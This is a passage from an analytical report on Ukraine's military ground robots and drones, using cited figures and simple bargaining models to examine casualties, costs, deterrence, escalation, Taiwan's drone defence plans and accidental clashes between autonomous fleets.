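Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly counts of supply and evacuation missions by ground robots. The figures up to October come from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), and November's comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The ministry first reported 25,143 missions for August and later revised that figure slightly.

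| 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| February | 7,960 | 284 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| April | 11,028 | 368 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| June | 16,663 | 555 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,398 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

The early growth came mainly from more units using robots. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*), while the number of missions per unit works out at 64 in January and 61 in May. Growth slowed by the autumn. The average number of missions per day rose 26 per cent in August and about 5 per cent in November. Units earn points for verified missions, so some of the increase may reflect more careful recording.

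The series leaves out combat missions, so it can't show their share of all missions. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a dedicated robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. Defense Magazine puts supply and evacuation at only about half of all missions. Other units may use their robots differently, but Bidochko reports that supply is also the robots' main role in Khartiia, one of the first units to attack with robots alone.

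### Fewer people exposed

Trucks can bring supplies only part of the way to the front. Soldiers then transfer the loads to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on their backs. Bidochko writes that some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Robots replace soldiers on the last stretch of the supply route, which is the most dangerous.

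A supply robot therefore leaves Ukraine's attrition coefficient against Russian soldiers as it was, but it lowers the number of Ukrainians whom Russian drones can hit. If soldiers make N trips across exposed ground each day, and each trip has a chance v of ending in a casualty, they suffer vN casualties. If robots take over a share s of the trips, this falls to

casualties per day = v(1 − s)N

The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tonnes in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. At an assumed 20 kilograms per soldier, that is 15,000 loads, or roughly 500 a day. If soldiers had carried them all, and one trip in 200 had ended with a soldier killed or wounded (an invented rate), the brigade would have taken about 75 casualties that month. Vehicles and heavy drones would have carried some of the loads, so the robots probably prevented fewer casualties than that.

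In 2024 Ukraine's General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. If losses fell by 30 per cent in the earlier example of an army that loses 40 soldiers a day and receives 30, it would lose 28 a day and grow by two a day without killing any more of the enemy. An enemy that relied on FPV drones would have to launch 43 per cent more of them to cause 40 losses a day again.

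The 30 per cent figure is an upper limit estimated with a model. Bidochko adds that it applies to Ukraine's conditions, where the front moves little and supplies repeatedly follow the same routes. The figure could shrink if Russian pilots who find fewer people on the supply routes attack the trenches instead.

Destroying the enemy's supply robots can put its soldiers back at risk. Ukraine claims more than 4,000 hits on Russian ground robots in 2026 and argues that Russia now has to use soldiers and armoured vehicles to deliver supplies instead (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). But the Ukrainian General Staff's count for the whole war was 3,213 in late November. The larger figure may include robots that were damaged but not destroyed.

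### Six robots for one soldier

In autumn 2025 a wounded Ukrainian soldier lay in a Russian-controlled settlement for 33 days with a tourniquet on. Ukrainian crews sent six robots to fetch him, four from neighbouring units, and lost all six. ArmyInform writes that mines blew some up, FPV drones burned others, and Russian soldiers shot some at close range.

The seventh robot, a MAUL, got through. It hit a mine and drove 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. A drone dropped a munition on it, but the robot's armoured capsule protected the soldier inside. The trip took almost six hours, and he survived.

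By loss-exchange ratio the operation was a complete failure, since Ukraine lost six machines and the robots destroyed nothing. If all six were MAULs, they cost between $143,000 and $214,000. Whether that was too much depends on how one prices the soldier:

| Measure | Value of the soldier | Were six robots worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a recruit (Russia) | $34,000 | No |
| Payment to the family (Ukraine) | $350,000 | Yes |
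| Replacement time | Near zero if he can't fight again | No |
| Value of a life saved (United States) | $13 million | Yes, easily |

The rescue is not justified if we count only the soldier's future use to the army. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is a good reason not to rely on such measures alone. Soldiers who expect a rescue may also be more willing to hold an exposed position, a military benefit that none of the equations include.

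The robots probably saved one life, because the realistic alternative was to leave the soldier where he was. A total of 25 would also include the rescuers they spared, since a conventional evacuation vehicle has a crew of four and six failed attempts could have killed or wounded 24 people. But a commander would almost certainly have stopped long before the sixth attempt.

The decision to send a seventh robot should depend on its chance of success, not on the six earlier losses, which stopping would not recover. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance and each failure destroys a $35,000 robot, six robots are lost on average before a rescue succeeds, at a cost of $210,000. If the chance is one in 50, the average is 49 robots and $1.7 million. The lost robots could also have carried supplies, and if soldiers had to carry those loads instead, the rescue moved some of the risk to them.

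ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Ukrainian units lost two robots before they brought out a soldier with a gunshot wound. Armies publicise the rescues that succeed, so two such cases can't show how many robots armies lose in an average rescue.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked Russian positions near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists 18 robots with two anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers, and eight with explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. People steered the robots remotely, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

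24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) cites Russian sources who say that FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the attack. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) also concludes that the Russian drones won. The details come mainly from the Russian side, and it is unclear how many robots survived.

The robots were slow and expensive compared with the drones that attacked them. Korshak, in *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, reports a price of about $25,000 for a basic unarmed robot, so the 28 may have cost $700,000 or more. For the same money, Russia could have used 50 FPV drones, at $500 each, against each robot. The fastest robots Korshak saw moved at about 10 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a robot is exposed for two hours while it crosses the 20 kilometres in which, according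 to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves.

Lanchester's square law would exaggerate the strength of this force because it assumes that every unit keeps firing until it is destroyed. The anti-tank launchers fire once each, so the 18 robots carrying them had 36 shots between them, and the eight explosive robots could each attack only once. Only the two robots with grenade launchers could keep firing.

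Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack of the same size could succeed. Hughes's equation suggests that success depends on how many robots arrive together. Suppose the Russian drone crews can stop 30 robots in one attack. They would stop all 28 robots in an attack today, and all 28 in another next week if they had replaced their drones by then. If all 56 attacked together, 26 would get through, but Ukraine would need twice as many operators and control links at once.

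24 Канал writes that the attack's main success was that no Ukrainian infantryman was at risk. This is an achievement only if the commander would otherwise have sent infantry, because not attacking would also have put none at risk. When machines fight machines, neither side loses people unless the other finds its crews. The attack used up robots, drones and the crews' time, and Ukraine appears to have gained no ground from it.

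Smaller attacks have gone better. In May three robots took part in a successful local assault, in which one distracted the defenders and another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how drone operators near Dobropillya used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind the line. In April Ukraine's presidential office reported that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots*.

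### Can a robot hold ground?

The best evidence that a ground robot can hold a position in place of soldiers comes from summer 2025, when a single robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts the robot's price at $10,000 to $30,000 and reports that infantry would otherwise have had to hold the position. Drones watched the area continuously and sent the positions of approaching Russians to the operator, who controlled the gun remotely. Korshak heard of another robot that held a position alone for nearly a week.

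These robots stopped the enemy from using a piece of ground, which is only part of what infantry do. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report, notes that robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. At least two Russians have surrendered to NC13's robots, but a robot can't search a cellar for soldiers who haven't surrendered. If the enemy gets into the trench, the army still needs soldiers to retake it.

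A robot also needs an unbroken control link. RAND notes that jamming, weather and terrain can interrupt a radio link, while a cable can break and limits the robot's range. Many Ukrainian robots now use the Starlink satellite network, but Bidochko reports that Russia has begun to jam it with dedicated equipment. Soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can keep fighting, but a cut link would disable every robot that depended on it, so an army that held long stretches of its line with robots could lose them all at once.

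The 45-day defence shows that a robot can hold a suitable position with constant help from the air. It doesn't show how often this works, since robots that lose their positions quickly get less publicity. For now, robots seem most useful for covering gaps between infantry positions, where they can delay an attack until soldiers or drones respond.

The Third Army Corps wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) stresses that this is one corps's ambition, not a target for the whole army. 24 Канал reports that robots effectively replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during the corps's September and October offensive near Lyman. That figure is hard to take literally, because Ukraine's robots made about 980 supply and evacuation missions a day along the whole front in those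 months. Even if this corps had made all of them, each daily mission would have had to replace six soldiers. The claim is more plausible if it counts the loads soldiers would have carried, since a robot carrying 200 to 300 kilograms does the work of 10 to 15 people on that trip.

### The people the robots still need

Korshak visited a Ukrainian robot battalion and estimated that it had 200 to 250 people to run dozens of robots. If it had 50 robots, that would be four or five people per robot. Besides operators, the unit needed intelligence staff, mechanics, drivers to tow the robots forward on trailers, and guards for the trailers. The commander had more robots than he could staff, and told Korshak that people were the bottleneck.

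The evacuation robots don't reduce the number of people needed either. A squad leader quoted in ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025) says the MAUL replaces a vehicle crewed by four people but takes at least three to control, and usually six. The benefit is that its operators can stay far from the route.

A similar calculation applies to holding ground. Suppose one person operates the robot and another flies the drone above it, with both jobs staffed around the clock in eight-hour shifts. That takes six people a day, compared with the two or three soldiers who usually hold a Ukrainian forward position. The robot may save lives, but using it takes more people, which is a problem for an army short of soldiers.

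Repairing and replacing robots adds to the work. The head of Tencore, a Ukrainian robot manufacturer, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day. Korshak's hosts said losing even one was serious and didn't happen every week. The difference is probably due to how much risk each unit takes with its machines. Losing five robots a day, at $12,000 each, costs $60,000. If the robots prevent at least one death every five days, the brigade spends less on lost robots than Ukraine would pay to the dead soldiers' families.

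## Deterrence and escalation when losses are cheap to replace

A state that loses robots instead of soldiers can keep fighting for longer, which may discourage others from attacking it, but it may also be quicker to start a war. Deterrence by denial persuades an opponent not to attack by making an attack likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains.

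In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) defines escalation as a crisis growing in intensity or scope. A state escalates vertically when it uses more force against its rival, and horizontally when it expands the fight to new places.

### War as a failed bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war destroys lives and property. Because of these losses, some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting.

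Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points to each of them. The attacker would win a war with a chance of p per cent and would pay a cost of a points, and the defender would pay d points. These costs include deaths and political damage as well as money. By fighting, the attacker can expect p − a points, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. The defender can expect 100 − p − d, so it will concede up to p + d. The deals that both prefer to war therefore run from p − a to p + d, and

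width of the bargaining range = a + d

If the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a war costs each side 20 points, both prefer any deal that gives the attacker between 40 and 80 points. Cheap machines change these limits:

| | Attacker's minimum | Defender's maximum | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs each side 20 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Attacker's cost falls to 5 | 55 | 80 | 25 |
| Defender's cost falls to 5 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
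| Both costs fall to 5 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| Defender's cost falls to 5 and attacker's chance to 50% | 30 | 55 | 25 |

Suppose the attacker holds 50 points. If a war would bring it losses worth 20 points, it does better to keep what it has. If those losses fall to 5 points, it can expect a net 55 from a war, so it will fight unless the defender offers more. The defender could still prevent the war, for example by letting the attacker have 60 points. In this model, cheaper losses let a state demand better terms but do not cause a war by themselves.

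The last row of the table shows deterrence by denial. The defender's machines make the attacker less likely to win, so the attacker is again content with its 50 points. Deterrence by punishment would instead raise the attacker's cost.

A narrower range of acceptable deals is still dangerous, because governments have to guess each other's limits and have reasons to exaggerate their own strength. A deal in the middle of a 40-point range leaves each side 20 points better off than fighting, so a misjudgement of 10 points does no harm. In a 10-point range, each side gains only 5 points, and the same misjudgement could lead to war.

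The range does not always narrow, though, because an attacker's machines may also make the war more costly for the defender. If they lower the attacker's cost of war by 15 points and raise the defender's by 15, the range stays 40 points wide but shifts up to 55–95. Both sides in Ukraine have huge numbers of drones, and the war is still extremely costly for both.

### The case that cheap machines deter

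An attacker may hope that the defender or its allies will tire of losing people. Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015) quotes the political scientist Amy Zegart, who argues that America's opponents could once count on growing pressure to bring the troops home. Because drones have no families and do not come back in coffins, she argues, the United States could keep fighting until it won. A state with armed drones can therefore make cheap but believable threats against opponents that have none, according to Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*.

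Suppose a dispute is worth 10 points to a state. If the state would lose 20 points by fighting, its threat to fight is a bluff. If machines reduce that loss to 5 points, the state would gain by carrying out the threat.

The main objection is that a cheap threat reveals little about how much a government cares. A bluffing government will not spend much to back its threat, so high spending is evidence that it is serious. Sending 1,000 drones at $35,000 each shows only that the dispute is worth $35 million to the government. Stationing 1,000 soldiers in the path of an attack shows much more, because their deaths would make it very hard for the government to back down. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* points out that autonomous weapons reduce the human, financial and political burden of using force. A government that avoids this burden also loses a way to prove its resolve.

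Which argument is stronger depends on what the opponent doubts. Cheap machines are evidence that a state can bear a long war, but having more of them will not convince an opponent that doubts the state would send people if the machines failed.

There is little evidence on how well threats work when they rely on uncrewed systems. In a wargame with autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems might not look like a weaker security commitment. The Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021) summarises an article on counterterrorism in which Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto conclude that armed drones do terrorists great harm but are poor at conveying clear threats and promises of restraint. People who expect a strike whatever they do have little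 reason to comply. This problem may be smaller between two governments that can talk to each other.

A practical objection in War on the Rocks, an American security policy publication, is that drones that could not survive enemy air defences were of little use for making threats, because the state could not carry out those threats. The objection was strong when armed drones were few and slow, but it is weaker now that Russia can launch thousands a month and accept that Ukraine will shoot most of them down. Surveillance drones can also help to deter surprise attacks by giving the defender time to prepare.

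A country can resist indefinitely only if its supply of drones, parts and crews never runs out. Ukraine comes closest to having such a supply of drones, with a reported output of 10 million a year. Its drones have helped to stop Russia from gaining much ground, but they have not persuaded Russia to end the war, even after an estimated 720,000 Russian deaths. The war is an imperfect test of deterrence because Ukraine had no such fleet when Russia invaded in 2022, and a government that has already lost so much in a war may be harder to dissuade than one that has not yet started fighting.

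### The case that they invite war

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, uses game theory to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only slightly to the incentive to attack.

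The dissertation also considers whether robots make the public more willing to support a war. In its scenario, robots had no significant effect on Russian support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. Lin-Greenberg, by contrast, cites several studies of the United States in which presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. He also notes research suggesting that Americans care more about a war's aims and its chance of success than about casualties.

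Fear of casualties probably restrains some governments much more than others. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove a restraint that has had little visible effect on its leaders. It could make more difference in a democracy whose voters would punish the government for a few dozen deaths.

A state can use drones to attack an opponent with weak air defences while risking almost none of its own people. But conquering territory still requires people to occupy the ground, and the defender's machines can kill them. Cheap machines therefore reduce the attacker's risk of casualties more in raids and air strikes than in conquest. This fits Lin-Greenberg's view, as reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

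### Reasons to strike first

The bargaining range above assumes that a side's chance of winning is the same whoever attacks first. In Hughes's equations, a salvo can put the enemy's launchers out of action before they fire, so the order matters. Suppose the attacker has a 65 per cent chance of winning if it strikes first and 45 per cent if the defender does. The attacker now wants at least 65 − a, and the defender will concede at most 45 + d, so

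width of the range = a + d − advantage of striking first

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 points, and A expects to win 65 points in a war if it strikes first but 45 if B does. If each side's losses in a war are worth 20 points, A will accept a deal that gives it at least 45 and B will concede up to 65, so any deal in that range is possible. If machines reduce each side's losses to 5 points, A wants at least 60 and B will concede no more than 50, so no deal is safe from a first strike. Giving A 55 points and B 45 would leave them with more in total than a war would, but either could gain 5 points by striking first.

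Robert Powell (2006) calls this a commitment problem. Both sides could promise not to strike, but neither could rely on the other's promise. Cheap replacement makes the problem worse because it lowers the cost of war, so a smaller first-strike advantage is enough to outweigh that cost.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect swarms of fully autonomous weapons to strengthen the incentive to strike first. Such swarms would cost little, put few of the attacker's soldiers at risk, and be hard to stop because they would arrive from many directions at once. They accept that a weapon's low price does not necessarily make a state more likely to use it, but they worry about the combination of these traits, especially if swarms could attack nuclear forces or the systems that command them. Even a strike with little chance of success could make nuclear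 rivals more nervous.

In June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from lorries near Russian airbases and destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the attack left most of Russia's nuclear forces intact, so it does not show how a state would react if it feared losing all of them.

Cheap machines can also reduce the advantage of striking first. An aircraft carrier is a single valuable target, but a first salvo might find only a few of thousands of small drones hidden in garages and warehouses. In the example where each side loses 5 points by fighting, a deal becomes possible again if the advantage of striking first falls below 10 points. The machines' effect on stability therefore depends partly on how well their owner hides them and their crews.

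### Reasons to strike before production grows

Powell also shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war. Suppose an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of winning today, but the defender is building drone factories that will reduce this to 30 per cent in two years. The attacker would lose 20 points by fighting and the defender 5, whoever wins. The attacker can expect a net 50 points from fighting now, but once the factories are running, the defender will concede at most 35. The defender could promise to concede 50 later, but would have no reason to keep that promise.

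If the attacker receives nothing in the meantime, it has a reason to fight now when

fall in its chance of winning > a + d

Here the fall is 40 points and the two sides' combined loss from war is 25. If their combined loss were 50 points, waiting would be better. The defender could also try to gain time by making concessions now, which is easier when the shift is slow.

Drones can shift the military balance faster than most weapons, as the growth of Ukraine's FPV output has shown. But a plan to build more drones gives a rival little reason to attack unless it believes that the drones will be built and will work. The rival can also expand its own production, and if its chance of winning stays the same, it gains nothing by attacking sooner.

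### Taiwan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines would attack the invasion fleet and give other forces time to arrive. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that the plan would suit Taiwan's forces better than American ones. American forces based outside Taiwan would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer of them. The American LUCAS drone, for example, has a range of about 800 kilometres and could not reach the strait from Guam.

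The CNAS plan is an example of deterrence by denial, because it aims to convince China that it could not land enough troops to conquer Taiwan. The defence would begin about 80 kilometres from the coast, where long-range drones would damage ships and make them use up their interceptors. From 40 to 5 kilometres, sea mines would slow the landing craft and one-way attack drones would hit them. Short-range drones would attack during the last 5 kilometres and on the beaches.

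China would probably jam communications, so many of the long-range machines would have to find and attack ships without contact with an operator. People would choose the area and time of the attack, but the machines would often choose which ship to hit. That would make them much closer to fully autonomous than most drones in Ukraine. Near the shore, pilots could still pick the targets of FPV drones, with onboard guidance for the final approach.

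The numbers look favourable at first. By the plan's own estimate, a raid by 100 drones similar to the Shahed would hit two or three ships, and adding 50 cruise missiles would raise the total to about ten. If every 100 drones hit 2.5 ships, damaging 50 ships would take 2,000 drones, which would cost $70 million at $35,000 each. Few of those ships would sink, but a ship that needs repairs cannot make the repeated crossings that an invasion requires. The estimated number of hits could be too low, because later raids would face warships with fewer interceptors left, or too high, if China surrounded its transports with decoys and cheap civilian boats.

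Taiwan is far from having enough drones. In 2025 the Taiwanese research institute DSET estimated that the country could make 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year, and the government aims for 180,000 by 2028. At its reported rate, Ukraine makes 10,000 in about nine hours. Taiwan's drones are also more expensive because its manufacturers avoid Chinese parts.

Ukraine receives parts and weapons over its land borders, but Taiwan is an island that China could blockade. If a blockade stopped the parts, Taiwan's replacement rate would fall towards zero once its factories used up their supplies. It could then no longer promise endless resistance, only resistance until its stock of drones ran out. Taiwan therefore depends much more than Ukraine on what it builds and stores before a war.

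China's position is much stronger. According to FlightGlobal's report on CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), China has a massive commercial drone industry that Taiwan cannot match. It is unclear how quickly that industry could switch to military drones, or how many it could build. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, predicts that China could launch swarms from land, ships or aircraft to attack an opponent's navy. China could also use drones to hunt for Taiwan's launch crews. If it did this well, its chance of winning would rise again, and so would the share it could demand in the bargaining model.

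American programmes have so far added few drones to Taiwan's stock. FlightGlobal reports that the United States approved the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 attack drones to Taiwan. That is about as many drones as Ukraine launches in an hour, although the Altius is larger than most Ukrainian FPV drones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced its own programme, Replicator, to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, but American forces still had too few LUCAS drones in the 2026 war with Iran.

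That war also left the United States with a shortage of Patriot interceptors that will last for years. The drones in the CNAS plan cannot replace these interceptors because they attack ships and slow aircraft rather than ballistic missiles. American bases in Japan and Guam would still need Patriot and THAAD interceptors to defend against Chinese missiles.

The shortage of interceptors and the planned growth of Taiwan's drone production both give China a reason to attack sooner. CNAS notes that Xi Jinping expects China's forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but describes the date as an internal benchmark, and being ready does not mean that China has decided to invade. China's own forces are also growing, and if its leaders expect this growth to outweigh Taiwan's drones and the restored American stocks, they should prefer to wait. Taiwan's drone output is now too small to alarm them much,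 so an attack to prevent a future "hellscape" seems unlikely unless that output starts to grow much faster.

Successful denial could also lead China to use other kinds of pressure. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026) finds that Taiwan is better prepared for a full invasion than for tactics short of war, such as the sabotage of undersea cables. This makes an invasion less appealing to China. Taiwan raised its defence spending to 3.32 per cent of GDP in 2026, the highest level since 2009, but drones intended for use against a landing fleet cannot protect undersea cables.

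### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg tested whether having people on board an aircraft affects how strongly a government responds when a rival shoots it down. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played a military planning cell that had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an invented American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed, remotely piloted Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

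| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a mission to the crash site | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Feared looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone chose measures such as diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, and most worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak. The teams that lost a crew also tried to limit the danger. One team chose to strike a single missile site from friendly airspace, although one member had argued for moving forces into position first.

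Seven teams are a small sample, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that these were exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited air strike. On average they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

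The participants were all American, most had a military background, and nobody was at risk. Elected leaders might worry more than they did about public anger. The teams also faced only one shootdown, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, especially from a state with few drones.

Real cases give some support to the idea that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but when Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew kept the incident from starting a wider war. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if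 someone had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

But the two Russian cases differed in more than the crew, and governments do not always retaliate when people die. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane with 31 people on board. The United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike.

Restraint after each loss may not make war less likely overall, because losses may become more frequent. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. Suppose a state loses two crewed aircraft a year and each loss has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a serious clash, giving an expected 0.2 clashes a year. If the state switches to drones and the chance falls to 1 per cent, losing more than 20 drones a year would raise the expected number of clashes above 0.2.

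These results concern only attacks on drones. A drone that kills soldiers or civilians may provoke as much anger as a missile that does the same. In the 2026 war, the United States had no obvious reason to show restraint just because Iran's drones carried no pilots.

### How attrition widens a war

In a war of attrition, the danger of escalation comes from each side's efforts to slow the other's replacement of drones, since neither treats the loss of a single drone as a crisis. If an army destroys thousands of drones a day and the enemy's factories replace them all, its commanders will want to strike the factories. Ukraine's scattered drone workshops are often in towns, so Russian attacks on them also endanger people uninvolved in the war effort.

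Moving Ukrainian production to Britain or Estonia protects it but can spread the war to other countries. To stop this production directly, Russia would have to attack a NATO country, which could bring the whole alliance into the war. That risk has probably helped protect these factories so far.

A side that is losing too many soldiers can also order a mobilisation. This raises the political stakes, because many more families then have someone in the war. A leader who has called up 300,000 people may find it harder to accept a compromise. The opponent may also expect a larger attack and act before the new soldiers are ready, just as a rival might attack before new factories open.

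In the worst case, a nuclear-armed state that is running out of soldiers threatens to use nuclear weapons. Putin did this in September 2022, after Ukraine broke through weakly held Russian lines near Kharkiv. He announced a partial mobilisation and, in the same speech, threatened to use all the means at Russia's disposal to defend its territory. The threat did not stop Ukraine, which retook the city of Kherson two months later. Russia relied on the newly mobilised soldiers rather than nuclear weapons.

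A state that expects to do badly in a war has a stronger reason to gamble. Suppose it expects only 10 points if it keeps fighting, but a nuclear threat has a 20 per cent chance of forcing a deal worth 50. Ignoring other risks, the threat is worth 18 points (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10). If the threat also carries a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 1,000 points, its value falls to about 8, less than the 10 expected from fighting on. A government that underestimated that risk, or whose leaders feared losing power more than they feared a wider war, might still make the threat.

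Any strategy that aims to inflict casualties faster than an opponent can replace them has a weakness, because success gives the opponent more reason to escalate. Using cheap machines doesn't reduce that danger if the opponent is still losing people. A gradual shortage of soldiers may be less dangerous than a sudden collapse because it leaves time to negotiate.

### Clashes between autonomous fleets

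In Lin-Greenberg's scenario, people controlled the drones and the teams had half an hour to think. The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, published by the Australian Defence College, therefore treats the effects of autonomy as a separate question. Autonomous machines might fire at each other before anyone decides to start a fight.

Altmann and Sauer describe how two rivals' swarms could start fighting by accident. The rivals deploy the swarms close to each other during a crisis, and each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because it could be destroyed if it waits. One swarm fires because its software mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket, or because a machine malfunctions, and the other fires back. The two governments could not have tested this interaction beforehand, because neither would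 have access to the other's software.

Opposing autonomous weapons could interact in unexpected ways, as other algorithms already have. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading played an essential role, share prices collapsed until safeguards suspended trading. No authority can suspend a battle between two states. During the Cold War, people had at least 10 to 30 minutes to check most warnings of a missile attack, and they recognised several false alarms in time.

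The comparison shows that such runaway reactions are possible, but not how likely they are between military fleets. Larger fleets would add to the risk because encounters become more frequent as either side's fleet grows. If two fleets have 1,000 close encounters a month, and each encounter has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to accidental fire, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 11 per cent. If both fleets become ten times as large and mix in the same way, they would have 100,000 encounters a month and average one incident a month.

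The experimental evidence is mixed. In RAND's 2020 wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, which could be dangerous if the other side misread the signal. According to the study, machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

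CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. Because people made the decisions, the results are reassuring about how leaders would plan but provide little evidence of what two swarms would do within a few seconds.

Uncrewed systems can also cause accidental escalation without being fully autonomous. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that operators outside the region may know less about the local commander's instructions, and that they may face less scrutiny because their own side has fewer people at risk. They could then take a provocative action that their government's leaders never intended.

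An accidental clash need not become a war. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that if it destroyed only machines, leaders would often prefer a protest to an air strike. The danger is greater if crewed ships are nearby, if the machines continue to attack without new orders, or if either side believes that the first shots were deliberate. Altmann and Sauer limit their warning to rivals that both have such weapons, as the United States and China may soon have in the Pacific. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about uncrewed fleets there. The game led to a call for Washington to lead on rules for avoiding collisions between uncrewed systems, even if China does not agree to them.

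## Human control of large autonomous fleets

People can control a machine's use of force by approving each strike, by supervising the machine and stopping it if something goes wrong, or by setting limits before it leaves. Most pilots of FPV drones in Ukraine use the first method, picking the target and steering the drone into it. An army can combine all three, but each makes different demands on people and radio links.

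### What each kind of control requires

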